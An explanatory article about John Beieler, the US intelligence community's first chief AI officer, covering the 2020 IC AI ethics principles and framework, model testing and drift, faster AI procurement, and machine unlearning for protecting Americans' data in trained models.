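# John Beieler on responsible AI in US intelligence: testing, data, privacy and the 2020 ethics principles

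## John Beieler and the 2020 AI ethics rules for US intelligence agencies

John Beieler is a political scientist who in 2024 became the first chief AI officer of the US intelligence community, the 18 government agencies (officially "elements") that do intelligence work. They include the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. When he took the AI post, Beieler was already head of science and technology at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. A chief AI officer is responsible for AI policy within a single agency or, in his case, across all of them.

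The agencies already had common guidance on AI ethics before Beieler started his job. ODNI published it in July 2020 as six Principles of AI Ethics for the Intelligence Community (the Principles) and an AI Ethics Framework (the Framework), which consists mostly of questions for staff who buy, build or use AI. Beieler signed neither document. Four years later, his job was to get 18 agencies that do very different work to manage AI in a similar way. His public remarks about that job cover many of the same topics as the 2020 guidance: testing, documentation, civil liberties and privacy.

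### From forecasting unrest to AI policy

Beieler earned all his degrees in political science, first at Louisiana State University and then at Pennsylvania State University. An interest in econometrics and statistics led him to machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. The Washington Times (2024), which interviewed him that August, reported that he used it to study protest movements, civil unrest, coups and changes of leadership. His early work helped him forecast violence in Afghanistan at the province level.

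Beieler worked as a data scientist at Caerus Associates and as a research scientist at a Johns Hopkins University centre for language technology. According to MeriTalk (2024), he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research arm, as a programme manager in 2017. He worked there on language technology, machine learning and the vulnerabilities of AI systems, and set up two research programmes, BETTER and SAILS. His official biography, ARLIS's *John Beieler, PhD*, also credits him with a crucial part in establishing AI assurance and security as a field within the intelligence community. That judgement is his current employer's, but his work on vulnerabilities means he had dealt with the ways AI fails before he had to write policy about it.

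In June 2019, ODNI chose John Beieler to run science and technology. (The University of Maryland's *John Beieler Named Executive Director of UMD’s Applied Research Laboratory* (2024) gives the date as July.) He also became chief AI officer in 2024, while keeping that job. A week before ODNI confirmed the appointment, the White House budget office had told every federal agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. ODNI's 2025 directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, required the director of national intelligence to designate one for the whole intelligence community.

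Beieler held the post for well under a year. He was due to take charge of the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) on 23 September 2024, and is still its executive director. ARLIS is one of 15 university research centres affiliated with the Defense Department, and the only one that specialises in intelligence and national security. Allison Curran later held the AI post at ODNI, according to its archived *Leadership* page.

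### The chief AI officers' council

Beieler confirmed his appointment on 4 April 2024, in a speech at a symposium of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a professional association. He led a council of the chief AI officers of all 18 agencies. According to Federal News Network's report on the speech, the council answered directly to Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, and had met every two weeks for the previous two months. It therefore began meeting around February, before the budget office issued its policy.

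ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Advances AI Efforts Pushing for an Agile IC* (2024) lists the council's remit as policy, standards, responsible practice, the government's needs and partnerships with industry. By August the council was mainly working to standardise rules across the agencies, and members called it the "CAIO Council", with the first word pronounced "chow". Beieler told The Washington Times that the group drafting those rules had grown out of a gathering of machine-learning specialists in the agencies more than five years earlier. It had since brought in lawyers, procurement staff and policy people, and he joked that AI was a "team sport".

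None of these reports mentions the council having the power to overrule an agency. In the April speech, Beieler described the council's purpose as "coordination". That fits a community whose agencies use AI for such different work. The NSA works on intercepted communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works on satellite pictures and maps.

### "A little bit paranoid by nature"

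"The intelligence community, we're a little bit paranoid by nature," Beieler told The Washington Times (2024) in an interview published on 25 July. He said the agencies therefore thought about all the downsides of both the AI they deployed and the AI their adversaries might use. The article ends with the reporter's paraphrase that the community regards advances in AI as more of an opportunity than a threat. The reporter attributes this view to the community rather than to Beieler personally, though he was speaking for the community throughout. The newspaper printed no reasons from him for putting opportunity first.

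Beieler was cautious partly because language models tend to hallucinate, or generate false answers, and because adversaries were exploring AI in combination with biotechnology and agriculture. He also told the Associated Press that he did not want the agencies to deploy a model quickly and find out two or three years later that it had "some emergent behavior that we did not anticipate" (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). He worried, too, about information that a model might turn out to contain. The often-repeated line that the intelligence community was not in "move-fast-and-break-things" mode is Bajak's, not Beieler's.

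Beieler also encouraged the use of AI in intelligence work. By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA had built to summarise unclassified and commercially available material. In his April speech Beieler promoted a new partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, to bring new products into intelligence work faster. He said that ODNI was changing its procurement rules so that it could work quickly with both large and small companies. He wanted those companies to do more than sell products, saying, "It's more than just buying the widget." In ClearanceJobs' paraphrase, analysts should learn the technology's failure modes, the particular ways it goes wrong, rather than write it off.

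William Hartung, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, was more sceptical. He told Bajak that the military and the intelligence agencies had a long record of promoting "miracle weapons" that fell short, and that agencies had to assess AI for potential abuse, such as unlawful surveillance. Beieler's warnings in the same article are about models that behave unexpectedly. An agency can also misuse a model that works as intended, and more caution about emergent behaviour would not prevent that. The 2020 documents address misuse more directly.

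All of these remarks come from a very small public record. Beieler's substantive statements on AI risk are the April speech, the Associated Press interview in May and the two Washington Times articles in July and August. The university had already announced his departure when those two articles appeared. The speech is available mainly in summaries. The organiser's summary, in INSA's *Spring Symposium* (2024), is one sentence on the community's forthcoming AI strategy, its workforce and the place of AI in daily analysis.

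Two podcasts came earlier. In *Catalyzing Computing Podcast Episode 26*, Douglas (2020) interviewed Beieler before an audience in Seattle about the technical problems facing the intelligence community. UT Austin's *Implied Powers Podcast Posts New Episode* (2021) announced a conversation on emerging technology and competition between great powers. An undated Nextgov event page lists him as a former chief AI officer, which suggests he has kept speaking since his move to Maryland, but the page contains only his biography. The press seems to have published no remarks of his on AI risk from 2025 or 2026. The available record is therefore mostly a serving official's account of his employer's policy and doesn't give a complete picture of his personal philosophy.

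### The six Principles

John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, approved the Principles and the Framework in June 2020, and ODNI released them on 23 July. Ben Huebner, who headed ODNI's office for civil liberties, privacy and transparency, and Dean Souleles, its chief technology adviser, presented them to reporters. Huebner credited the Framework to data scientists, lawyers, and privacy and civil liberties officers from across the intelligence community. Beieler ran science and technology at ODNI at the time and may well have had a view on the drafts. But ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) does not name him, and there is no evidence that he wrote any part of either text.

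The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* fit on one page. In substance they commit the agencies to the following:

- Respect the Law and Act with Integrity: agencies will respect human dignity, rights and freedoms in their use of AI, and will obey the law and the policies that protect privacy and civil liberties.
- Transparent and Accountable: agencies will be as open with the public and with their customers as security and the law allow, and will establish who is responsible for AI and its outcomes.
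- Objective and Equitable: agencies will take active steps to find and reduce bias.
- Human-Centered Development and Use: people will temper what the technology suggests with their own judgement, especially where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights.
- Secure and Resilient: agencies will follow best practice to make AI reliable, accurate and hard for an adversary to influence.
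- Informed by Science and Technology: agencies will work with one another and with outside researchers, and will use the advances that result.

The "customers" are the policymakers who read intelligence reports. None of the six principles is specific to intelligence work, and ODNI wanted them to be consistent with the Defense Department's principles, published in February 2020, and with others in the private sector. They supplement the community's existing code of professional ethics, but they create no new law and leave existing statutes, executive orders and policies unchanged. They express general norms that agencies should follow when applying those rules.

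### How the Framework works

Huebner told reporters that the Framework "really puts meat on the bones" of the Principles, as FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence* records. The document, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), groups its questions into ten areas:

1. purpose, meaning the goals of the AI and its risks
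2. legal obligations and policy
3. human judgment and accountability
4. undesired bias and objectivity
5. testing
6. builds, versions and evolutions of the AI
7. documentation
8. transparency, meaning how far people can explain and interpret an output
9. periodic review
10. stewardship, meaning who maintains the AI and answers for it

"This guide is not a checklist," the drafters wrote, adding that some of its ideas might not apply in every case. Staff begin with the risk rather than taking the same steps for every system. They state what they want to achieve, consider whether a method without AI would achieve it more safely, and estimate who might be harmed and how likely that is. This estimate determines how thoroughly they test the system, since testing has to be "commensurate with foreseeable risks". It also determines when and to what degree a human takes part.

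The drafters had a wide range of uses in mind, from basic business tasks to highly sensitive intelligence analysis. To take two examples that are not in the Framework, one agency might want a program to sort its staff's travel receipts, and another might want one to suggest which foreign phone numbers deserve an analyst's attention. For the first, a trial on last year's receipts and an occasional spot check might be enough. The second would need much more rigorous testing, and a person who knows they are accountable and weighs the suggestions before anyone acts on them.

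This is a sensible way to write one guide for 18 agencies, but much depends on the first estimate of risk, which is made by the agency that wants the system. If it rates the risk too low, it will test too little and bring people in too late, even if it answers every question in good faith. To guard against this, the Framework calls for lawyers, civil liberties officers, technologists and the eventual users to work through the questions together, so that the system's enthusiasts don't rate the risk alone. It sets no numerical thresholds or penalties. It does include a few firm requirements, such as that agencies must test every system for accuracy before deploying it, but it mostly leaves decisions to staff and gives them what Huebner called a "consistent approach to reasoned judgment".

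The drafters called the text, version 1.0, a "living document" and invited public comments. Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* described the text as six pages long and noted that the Pentagon had published an annex of about 80 pages with its own principles. Souleles said working groups were still preparing detailed standards and procedures for practitioners.

### Intended and undesired bias

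The Principles are ordinary, but Huebner argued that the intelligence agencies needed their own version because no one had a stronger reason to get AI right. Adversaries will attack an intelligence agency's systems, and policymakers have to understand its results well enough to apply their own judgement to them. Much of the work is also classified, so the public cannot check it. Breaking Defense expected accountability to come mostly from internal legal reviews and classified assessments by inspectors general.

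The Framework's treatment of bias shows most clearly how intelligence work departs from the usual rules. Most guidance on AI ethics treats bias as a fault, but intelligence agencies skew their systems on purpose. They choose data and design models to screen out irrelevant material, concentrate on particular foreign targets, and minimise the collection and use of US person information (information about American citizens, permanent residents and certain US organisations). If an agency removes US person information from a collection of messages, the remaining messages are a statistically biased sample of the whole, but the agency regards that bias as a protection, and a model that "corrected" it would do harm.

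The drafters therefore directed the agencies to counter only "undesired bias", which they defined as bias that could undermine the validity and reliability of analysis, harm individuals, or affect civil liberties. For instance, it could let the government intrude unduly on what people say, how they worship, where they travel or what they keep private. Such bias can enter when staff collect data, label it, choose a model, or even train the users. Souleles thought that analysts were well prepared for this. He said in C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) that they had to understand the sources of their data and the biases in them, which was "not substantially different" from what intelligence work had always required.

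The distinction is sound, but the same choice can fall on both sides of it. An agency may properly train a model on messages in a foreign target's language, and the model may then flag innocent people because they speak that language or practise the religion common among its speakers, a harm nobody intended. The Framework has no rule for separating the intended focus from the unintended harm, so staff have to look at how the model affects people as well as what its designers meant. Agencies are also to mitigate undesired bias only as far as is practicable "without undermining" the AI's "efficacy and utility". An agency that finds a harmful bias in a very useful model therefore has to weigh the harm against the usefulness, and the Framework does not specify how much usefulness the agency should be ready to give up.

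## Testing a model before and after it is put to use

In July 2024 Beieler told The Washington Times that the agencies lacked "a really good, consistent way of measuring" how models performed across the board. He said some models were good at coding but struggled to answer questions, while others had the opposite problem. As an example, the reporter cited OpenAI's results from March 2023. GPT-4 scored in the 88th percentile on the law school admissions test, up from the 40th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but the two did about equally well on the writing test of the Graduate Record Examinations.

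Beieler thought that models had "blown past" the Turing test "quietly". Alan Turing proposed the test as an "imitation game" in which a person tries to tell a computer from a human. Beieler doubted that anyone took this to mean that computers were sentient. The reporter also paraphrased him as saying that nobody was close to artificial general intelligence, which is AI that performs tasks and understands as well as people do. According to the same paraphrase, it was hard even to measure whether anyone could build it.

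That was his view in July 2024, and models have become much more capable since. In March 2025 the evaluator METR found that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that the length of task models could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR's method lets researchers compare models on a single scale, but the tasks are mostly in software, so a high result is weak evidence that a model can answer an analyst's questions.

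Beieler's complaint about measurement is connected to the worry he described to Bajak in May 2024 about "emergent behavior", which is something a model does that its developers neither built in nor predicted. Hallucination is easier to deal with, because agencies already know about it and can count false answers by checking a sample against the sources. Nobody can write a specific test for a behaviour they haven't thought of, so an agency also has to watch the model after deployment.

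The Framework contains questions about testing a model before and after it is put to use. ODNI's 2025 directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, turns some of them into duties, mainly in sections D.5.c, on approving a model for use, and D.5.e, on testing it afterwards.

### Choosing a metric and a pass mark

Under the U.S. Intelligence Community's Framework, staff first choose metrics that suit the risks, "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", and then decide what scores they require. They also consider how false positives and false negatives would affect the mission and the people under analysis. Section D.5.c of the directive similarly requires each agency to have a process for approving AI and ensuring it is appropriate for the "given use case". An agency that has approved a model for translating newspapers must therefore make a new decision before anyone uses it to screen intercepted messages.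 The directive does not set a metric or minimum score.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters. Suppose an agency has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 (1%) are relevant to an analyst's question. A model's recall is the share of relevant documents it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant documents it flags. With 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the model flags 950 of the 1,000 relevant documents and 4,950 of the 99,000 irrelevant ones. The analyst therefore receives 5,900 documents, and the model's precision, the share of these that are relevant, is 16%.

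Accuracy is the share of documents that the model sorts correctly, here 95%. But a program that flagged nothing would score 99%, because it would sort every irrelevant document correctly.

| Version of the model | Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 5% false positives | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% | 95.00% |
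| Stricter setting: 85% recall, 1% false positives | 850 | 150 | 990 | 46% | 98.86% |
| After drift: 80% recall, 5% false positives | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% | 94.85% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | none | 99.00% |

The better setting depends on the task. If the documents might contain warning of an attack, the first setting is probably right, since the analyst still reads 5,900 documents instead of 100,000 and misses only 50 relevant ones. If each flag sends a person's name to an investigator, 4,950 false alarms could do a lot of harm, and the stricter setting looks better even though it misses three times as many relevant documents. Engineers can't make this choice alone, which is a good reason for the Framework to have mission managers, analysts and customers judge the risks.

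### Testing for accuracy and for attacks

The U.S. Intelligence Community requires agencies to test every system for accuracy before deployment, under conditions that control for "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". The drafters probably meant "accuracy" loosely, since they list precision and recall beside it elsewhere. Taken literally, accuracy would be a poor requirement for the document model above.

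Staff also have to consider whether the model produces biased outcomes or an inappropriate feedback loop. In the example, a feedback loop could arise if the agency retrained the model only on documents the model had already flagged, because it would never learn from the ones it had missed.

Other questions are about attacks on the software, the AI framework beneath the model and the model itself. An adversary who worked out which phrases the document model responds to could avoid using them. Recall might then be far below 95% on the documents that matter most, and a test on ordinary documents would not reveal this. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief recommends that national security organisations also test with poisoned documents and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

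Section D.5.c of ODNI's directive lets staff use "malicious techniques" against their own agency's AI only for an authorised activity such as testing, and only if the agency's chief AI officer has approved this in advance. The precaution is reasonable, since a mock attack on a working system could damage it or expose secrets. But the clause doesn't require agencies to run such tests.

### What a vendor's secrecy can hide

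Agencies buy many of their models. The U.S. Intelligence Community's Framework includes questions about what risks come with the vendor's assumptions, motives and methods, what limits follow if the vendor claims that its methodology is proprietary, and what an agency must know at a minimum before it approves the product.

Secrecy can hide whether a vendor trained the model on the material the agency is using to test it. If it did, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Agencies can partly address this by testing with classified documents that no vendor should have seen. Secrecy can also hide that a vendor has replaced the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The agency's test results would then apply to a model it no longer uses.

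The approval process in D.5.c applies to commercial products as well as to models that agencies build, but the clause does not list what a vendor must disclose. Under section C.1.b of the directive, ODNI's rules do not apply when an agency evaluates a vendor or product only to decide whether to acquire it and does not otherwise use the product in its operations. An agency can therefore compare ten translation models without taking each one through the full procedure. The exemption would end if analysts began passing the trial translations to colleagues for use in real reports, and managers would have to notice this.

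### Recording results and watching for drift

Staff who follow the U.S. Intelligence Community's Framework record their test method, the results and any changes made in response. These records should allow another team to repeat the test, and should show an auditor which version of a model was in use at any given time and what it produced. Neither D.5.c nor D.5.e of the directive requires a written test report, but other parts of it cover records through audits and a shared register of models.

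Records of the first test also give the agency a baseline for detecting drift, a change in performance because the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. The Framework includes questions about how often to check for drift, who does it and how much drift is acceptable. Drift can have an innocent cause, such as a new slang term, or an adversary may cause it deliberately. Section D.5.e of ODNI's directive requires an agency to test for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals it sets to maintain the performance it needs. Agencies must also tell users how to report problems and must respond when a model performs outside expectations.

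Suppose the people writing the documents in the example adopt new code words, and recall falls from 95% to 80%. The model now misses 200 relevant documents instead of 50. The analyst may not notice, because the number of flags drops only from 5,900 to 5,750. Overall accuracy falls by 0.15 percentage points.

To see the loss, someone has to look among the documents the model did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain about two relevant documents on average, up from about 0.5 before the drift. That difference is too small to rely on. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 21, up from about five, which is a much clearer difference, but reading 10,000 documents is more work than reading everything the model flagged. It would take less work to give the model documents that analysts already know to be relevant and count how many it flags. These must be recent, because last year's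 would not contain the new code words.

An agency that chooses its own interval can choose one that is too long. The directive sets no threshold at which an agency must retrain or withdraw a model.

### The testing standards in law

Congress had already ordered ODNI to fill some of these gaps. An amendment of 22 December 2023 to section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code gave the director of national intelligence one year to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models. The guidelines had to cover continuous monitoring, the conditions for retraining or retiring a model, performance goals that agencies could enforce in contracts, and the conditions for testing against attacks. The director also had to set minimum documentation requirements for third-party products. Haines signed the directive, which cites this law as part of its authority, 26 days after the deadline.

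The provision closest to Beieler's complaint is a later one, section 6603 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which added subsection (d), on testing standards, to the same part of the code. The president signed the act into law on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The community's chief AI officer, or another officer whom the director designates, must now set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". These include benchmarks and methods for nine qualities, among them performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness, across common uses such as machine translation and object detection and recognition.

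The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before acquiring them. Section 6602 of the act requires every agency head to track and evaluate the performance of AI the agency has bought or built.

Common benchmarks would let the NSA and the CIA compare translation models on the same scale. But the uses Congress named are narrow, and their answers are fairly easy to check. Beieler's difficulty was with general-purpose models whose skills vary from task to task, and a benchmark for "appropriateness" will be much harder to write than one for translation. Subsection (d) has no deadline, and ODNI does not seem to have published any standards under it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported in May 2026, would further change the community's AI policies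 and standards.

### Faster buying since 2025

On 12 January 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries, asked companies for help with testing AI, according to Intelligence Community News' *DIA releases AI TEVV RFI* (2026). In its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026), the DIA wrote that it was "exploring methods" to develop standard, measurable metrics. It was particularly interested in automation that could test a system continuously, from development to daily use, and it needed methods that would work on networks at several levels of classification.

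The notice requested ideas and did not commit the DIA to buying anything. But it suggests that a major agency still lacked a mature way to measure its models almost 18 months after Beieler's interview.

That same week, the Pentagon, which includes the DIA, published a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense Intelligence Agency seeks AI validation tools*. In June, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. MeriTalk reported that agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could bring in advanced models quickly from several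 vendors. The memorandum also orders a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

John Ratcliffe, who approved the 2020 Principles as director of national intelligence, now runs the CIA and is among the strongest advocates of adopting AI quickly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) opens with remarks in which he said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach." *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) quotes his plan to experiment and then "course correct as we go".

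Thorough testing is hard to fit into that timetable. The DIA's chief AI officer said in GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve* that the agency can now acquire AI "in a matter of weeks, sometimes days". A vendor may replace a model before a six-month evaluation ends. This was already a problem in May 2024, when the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, told Bajak that the agency was trying all the major models and committing to none, partly because they kept overtaking one another.

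Labeling test documents is slow, but agencies can reduce the delay by reusing them. Analysts label a set for a particular task, and staff then run each new model on that set, adding new documents as the material changes. An article in The Cipher Brief similarly opposes any attempt to "slow-roll AI into irrelevance" and argues for routine checks, with clear thresholds for pausing or removing a tool.

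This is a good answer for a task like document screening. It is weaker against the emergent behaviour that worried Beieler, because a standard test measures only what its designers thought to include. Agencies would have to rely more on monitoring to catch such behaviour. Michelle Aten, chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told GovCIO Media that her agency would continuously monitor its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and withdraw any that behaved abnormally. An agent could still do damage before the agency withdrew it.

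Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the Pentagon is already putting speed ahead of testing. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the Pentagon took to award contracts for four commercial frontier models in 2025. The Pentagon had also recently halved its operational testing office. Khlaaf argued that, on the public evidence, the four models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems, and that independent assessors should check the companies' claims.

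Defenders of faster buying can reply that signing a contract does not put a model into use. Khlaaf accepts that some research and experimental contracts might not need such checks, but she thought these contracts did because the Pentagon had announced them as a response to "critical national security challenges". An intelligence agency can sign first and test afterwards, as long as it completes the approval process in D.5.c before analysts rely on the model. Delay also has risks. A writer in The Cipher Brief points out that staff tend to turn to unauthorised AI when their employer is slow to offer something secure and usable.

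That reply depends on having enough people to do the testing between purchase and use. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the Pentagon's arrangements in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that, in the same month, the office overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The military services and defence agencies do much of the work with their own staff, so those three people were not checking all 378 uses alone. Still, Khlaaf's concern looks well founded for the Pentagon. The figures do not cover the CIA, and the intelligence agencies publish too little about their tests for outsiders to judge whether they are doing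 better.

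## Tracing a model's data and protecting Americans' privacy

Beieler told Bajak in May 2024 that nobody could delete one piece of information from a large language model and offer a "robust empirical guarantee of that forgetting". Bajak quoted the remark while discussing US persons whose data may be embedded in such models, and called it one reason the agencies were slow to adopt generative AI.

Removing one American's record from a trained language model is harder than deleting it from a database, which keeps each record in its own place. During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares the model's predictions of each next word with the real text, and slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The next passage adjusts many of the same weights further. One record therefore has a tiny effect on many weights and on every later adjustment,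 and nobody can simply subtract that effect afterwards.

Deleting a record also doesn't always stop a model from learning the facts in it. If six documents give a woman's address, a model trained without one of them can still learn the address from the other five. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact may come from training records nobody can identify.

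### Retraining, sharding and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. Researchers compare the result with the model that training without those data would have produced. Training involves random choices, so a method counts as exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Full retraining meets this standard by definition, but the developer has to pay for another full training run.

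SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") is an exact method that takes less computing than full retraining. Developers split the data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. To delete a record, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it. In tests on a small image classifier in *IDSISA* (2026), full retraining took 80 to 100 hours for the largest number of deletion requests, and SISA took about 15.

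A model trained on a smaller shard is faster to retrain but learns from less data. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), splitting a set of film reviews into 200 shards instead of five cut the time to retrain one shard's model from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%. More shards also mean more models to run for every answer, as *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes. A review, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), calls such methods "rarely practical for modern LLMs" because they need special training pipelines and far more storage.

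Most researchers therefore work on approximate unlearning, which adjusts a finished model. One common technique runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, often alongside ordinary training on the rest to limit the damage. *SoK* (2026), a review of the wider field, counts nine papers on exact methods, 98 on approximate methods with no formal guarantee and 25 on "certified" methods. A certificate is a mathematical limit on how far the adjusted model can be from a retrained one. Many of the proofs assume that the training problem is convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, but training a large neural network is not a convex problem.

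Beieler's phrase "empirical guarantee" combines test evidence with guarantees, which this literature keeps separate. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses "certified" to mean close to the retrained model, not that a model has passed a test. Ten thousand prompts that fail to extract a record are good evidence, but the next prompt might succeed, so no set of tests could supply an empirical guarantee in the strict sense. Beieler probably meant the fairer standard of evidence strong enough for an agency to rely on.

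### How the claim has held up

The approximate methods still fall short of that standard. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven of them on Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, whom a model cannot have read about elsewhere. Each method had to make a model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the set. The researchers then checked four things:

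- whether the model had lost the unwanted answers
- whether it had kept the others
- whether an outsider could tell from its responses that someone had deleted something
- whether the provider could show, by comparing the model before and after, that the deletion had happened

None of the eleven methods passed all four checks on the 10% task. Ten damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. DPO preserved that knowledge and removed the unwanted answers, but an outsider could detect the deletion, which is also a privacy failure because it reveals that the data were once there.

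Tiwary and colleagues added their own fix, which raised the largest model's average scores for both forgetting and retention from about 0.75 to about 0.90. The original model drafts each answer, and drafts that seem to draw on the deleted data are rejected, so the provider must keep the original model running. The method filters answers well, but an agency with a legal duty to delete data would still hold everything the original model had learned.

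Two and a half years later, Beieler's claim still looks right for models trained in the usual way, but it is too strong for models designed to allow data removal. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built language models of up to 37 billion parameters out of modules. Each data owner trains a module only on its own data, alongside a frozen public model, and a router selects which modules process each word. Taking out a module removes all influence of its dataset. The owner could then retrain the module without the unwanted record and put it back. This guarantee comes from the design rather than from tests, and it does not cover data in the public model that all the modules depend on.

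Differential privacy offers another partial answer. Developers add random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) points out that a model trained this way already meets the certified standard for deleting any one record, with no further work. But the limit weakens quickly for groups of records. If a person appears in 100 records, ε becomes 10 and the factor about 22,000, which is too large to offer much protection.

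### What SAILS was meant to protect

Beieler had worked on a related problem at IARPA, where he led the creation of SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), according to his ARLIS biography. The programme aimed to prevent leaks of training data rather than to delete the data. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* describes two kinds of attack the programme was meant to stop. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data, such as recognisable features of a face, from a model. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. This could be sensitive in itself for an intelligence agency, since it might reveal whom the agency had been watching.

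Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) reported a plan for 24 months of work in four competitive rounds, covering text, face recognition and voice recognition. Teams had to defend models against both attackers who knew almost nothing about them and attackers who knew everything, while keeping the models fast and accurate. IARPA planned to start in November 2019, after Beieler's appointment at ODNI, so he shaped the programme but probably did not manage most of the research.

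This kind of defence makes a record harder to extract but leaves its influence in the model's weights. It would reduce the harm in the situation Beieler described to Bajak, but it would not let an agency delete the record from the model.

### One American's record

Suppose an agency has trained a model on a million documents split into ten equal shards, and then finds one American's record that it had no right to use. It retrains on the other 99,999 documents in that record's shard, which takes about a tenth of the original work. If three shards contain copies of the record, it must retrain on all three. The saving also shrinks as more records have to be removed. Ten records spread at random would fall in about 6.5 shards on average, so removing them together would take about 65% of the work of full retraining.

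The agency must also delete the record from its source files, search indexes and saved answers. Xu and colleagues warn that stores like these can reintroduce information after a successful change to the model.

If the record was used to train a foundation model that the agency bought, the agency cannot retrain the model without it, because it has neither the vendor's training data nor the means to repeat the training. It can filter outputs that mention the person, but someone who gets around the filter may still recover the information. It can limit the model to tasks and staff for which the record is unlikely to matter. It can also drop the model, which is the only one of these options that ends its possession of what the model learned, but it would probably consider that excessive for a single record.

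In a common intermediate case, the record was in documents that the agency itself used to fine-tune a vendor's model (to train it further for a particular job). Staff can then go back to the vendor's version and repeat the fine-tuning without the record. That is much less work than training a foundation model, but staff must have kept the vendor's version and an exact list of the documents.

### From lawful data to marked output

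The 2020 Framework and the 2025 directive cover the record-keeping that makes such a repair possible. Beieler left ODNI before Avril Haines signed the directive, but he had discussed it while it was being prepared. The Washington Times paraphrased him in May 2024 as saying that ODNI wanted the directive to give the agencies a common understanding of the lines they must not cross.

Under the US Intelligence Community's Framework, staff should first establish that they may use the data by identifying the authorities, agreements and contracts behind every source of training, testing and operational data. For example, they should use records covered by the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on federal files about individuals, only for a purpose compatible with the original one. Section D.3.b of ODNI's directive requires agencies to train or fine-tune AI only on synthetic data or on data that they lawfully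 obtained and lawfully use. This rule also applies to anyone who trains a model on an agency's behalf, but not to what a vendor did before the agency became a customer. For models whose training data may contain US person information, the directive relies on further guidance from the chief AI officer.

Section D.3.c requires more guidance on using AI to analyse US person information, and the attorney general's rules prevail if the two conflict. Sections D.3.d and D.3.e add impact assessments and privacy safeguards. The safeguards must at least include following ODNI's ethics guidance.

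Next, staff check whether the data suit the task. The Framework's questions cover how complete the data are, whether they represent the intended subject and how closely they match the data the model will process in use. For example, a model trained on formal newspaper Arabic might do badly with text messages in dialect, even if every article was lawfully obtained and accurately labelled.

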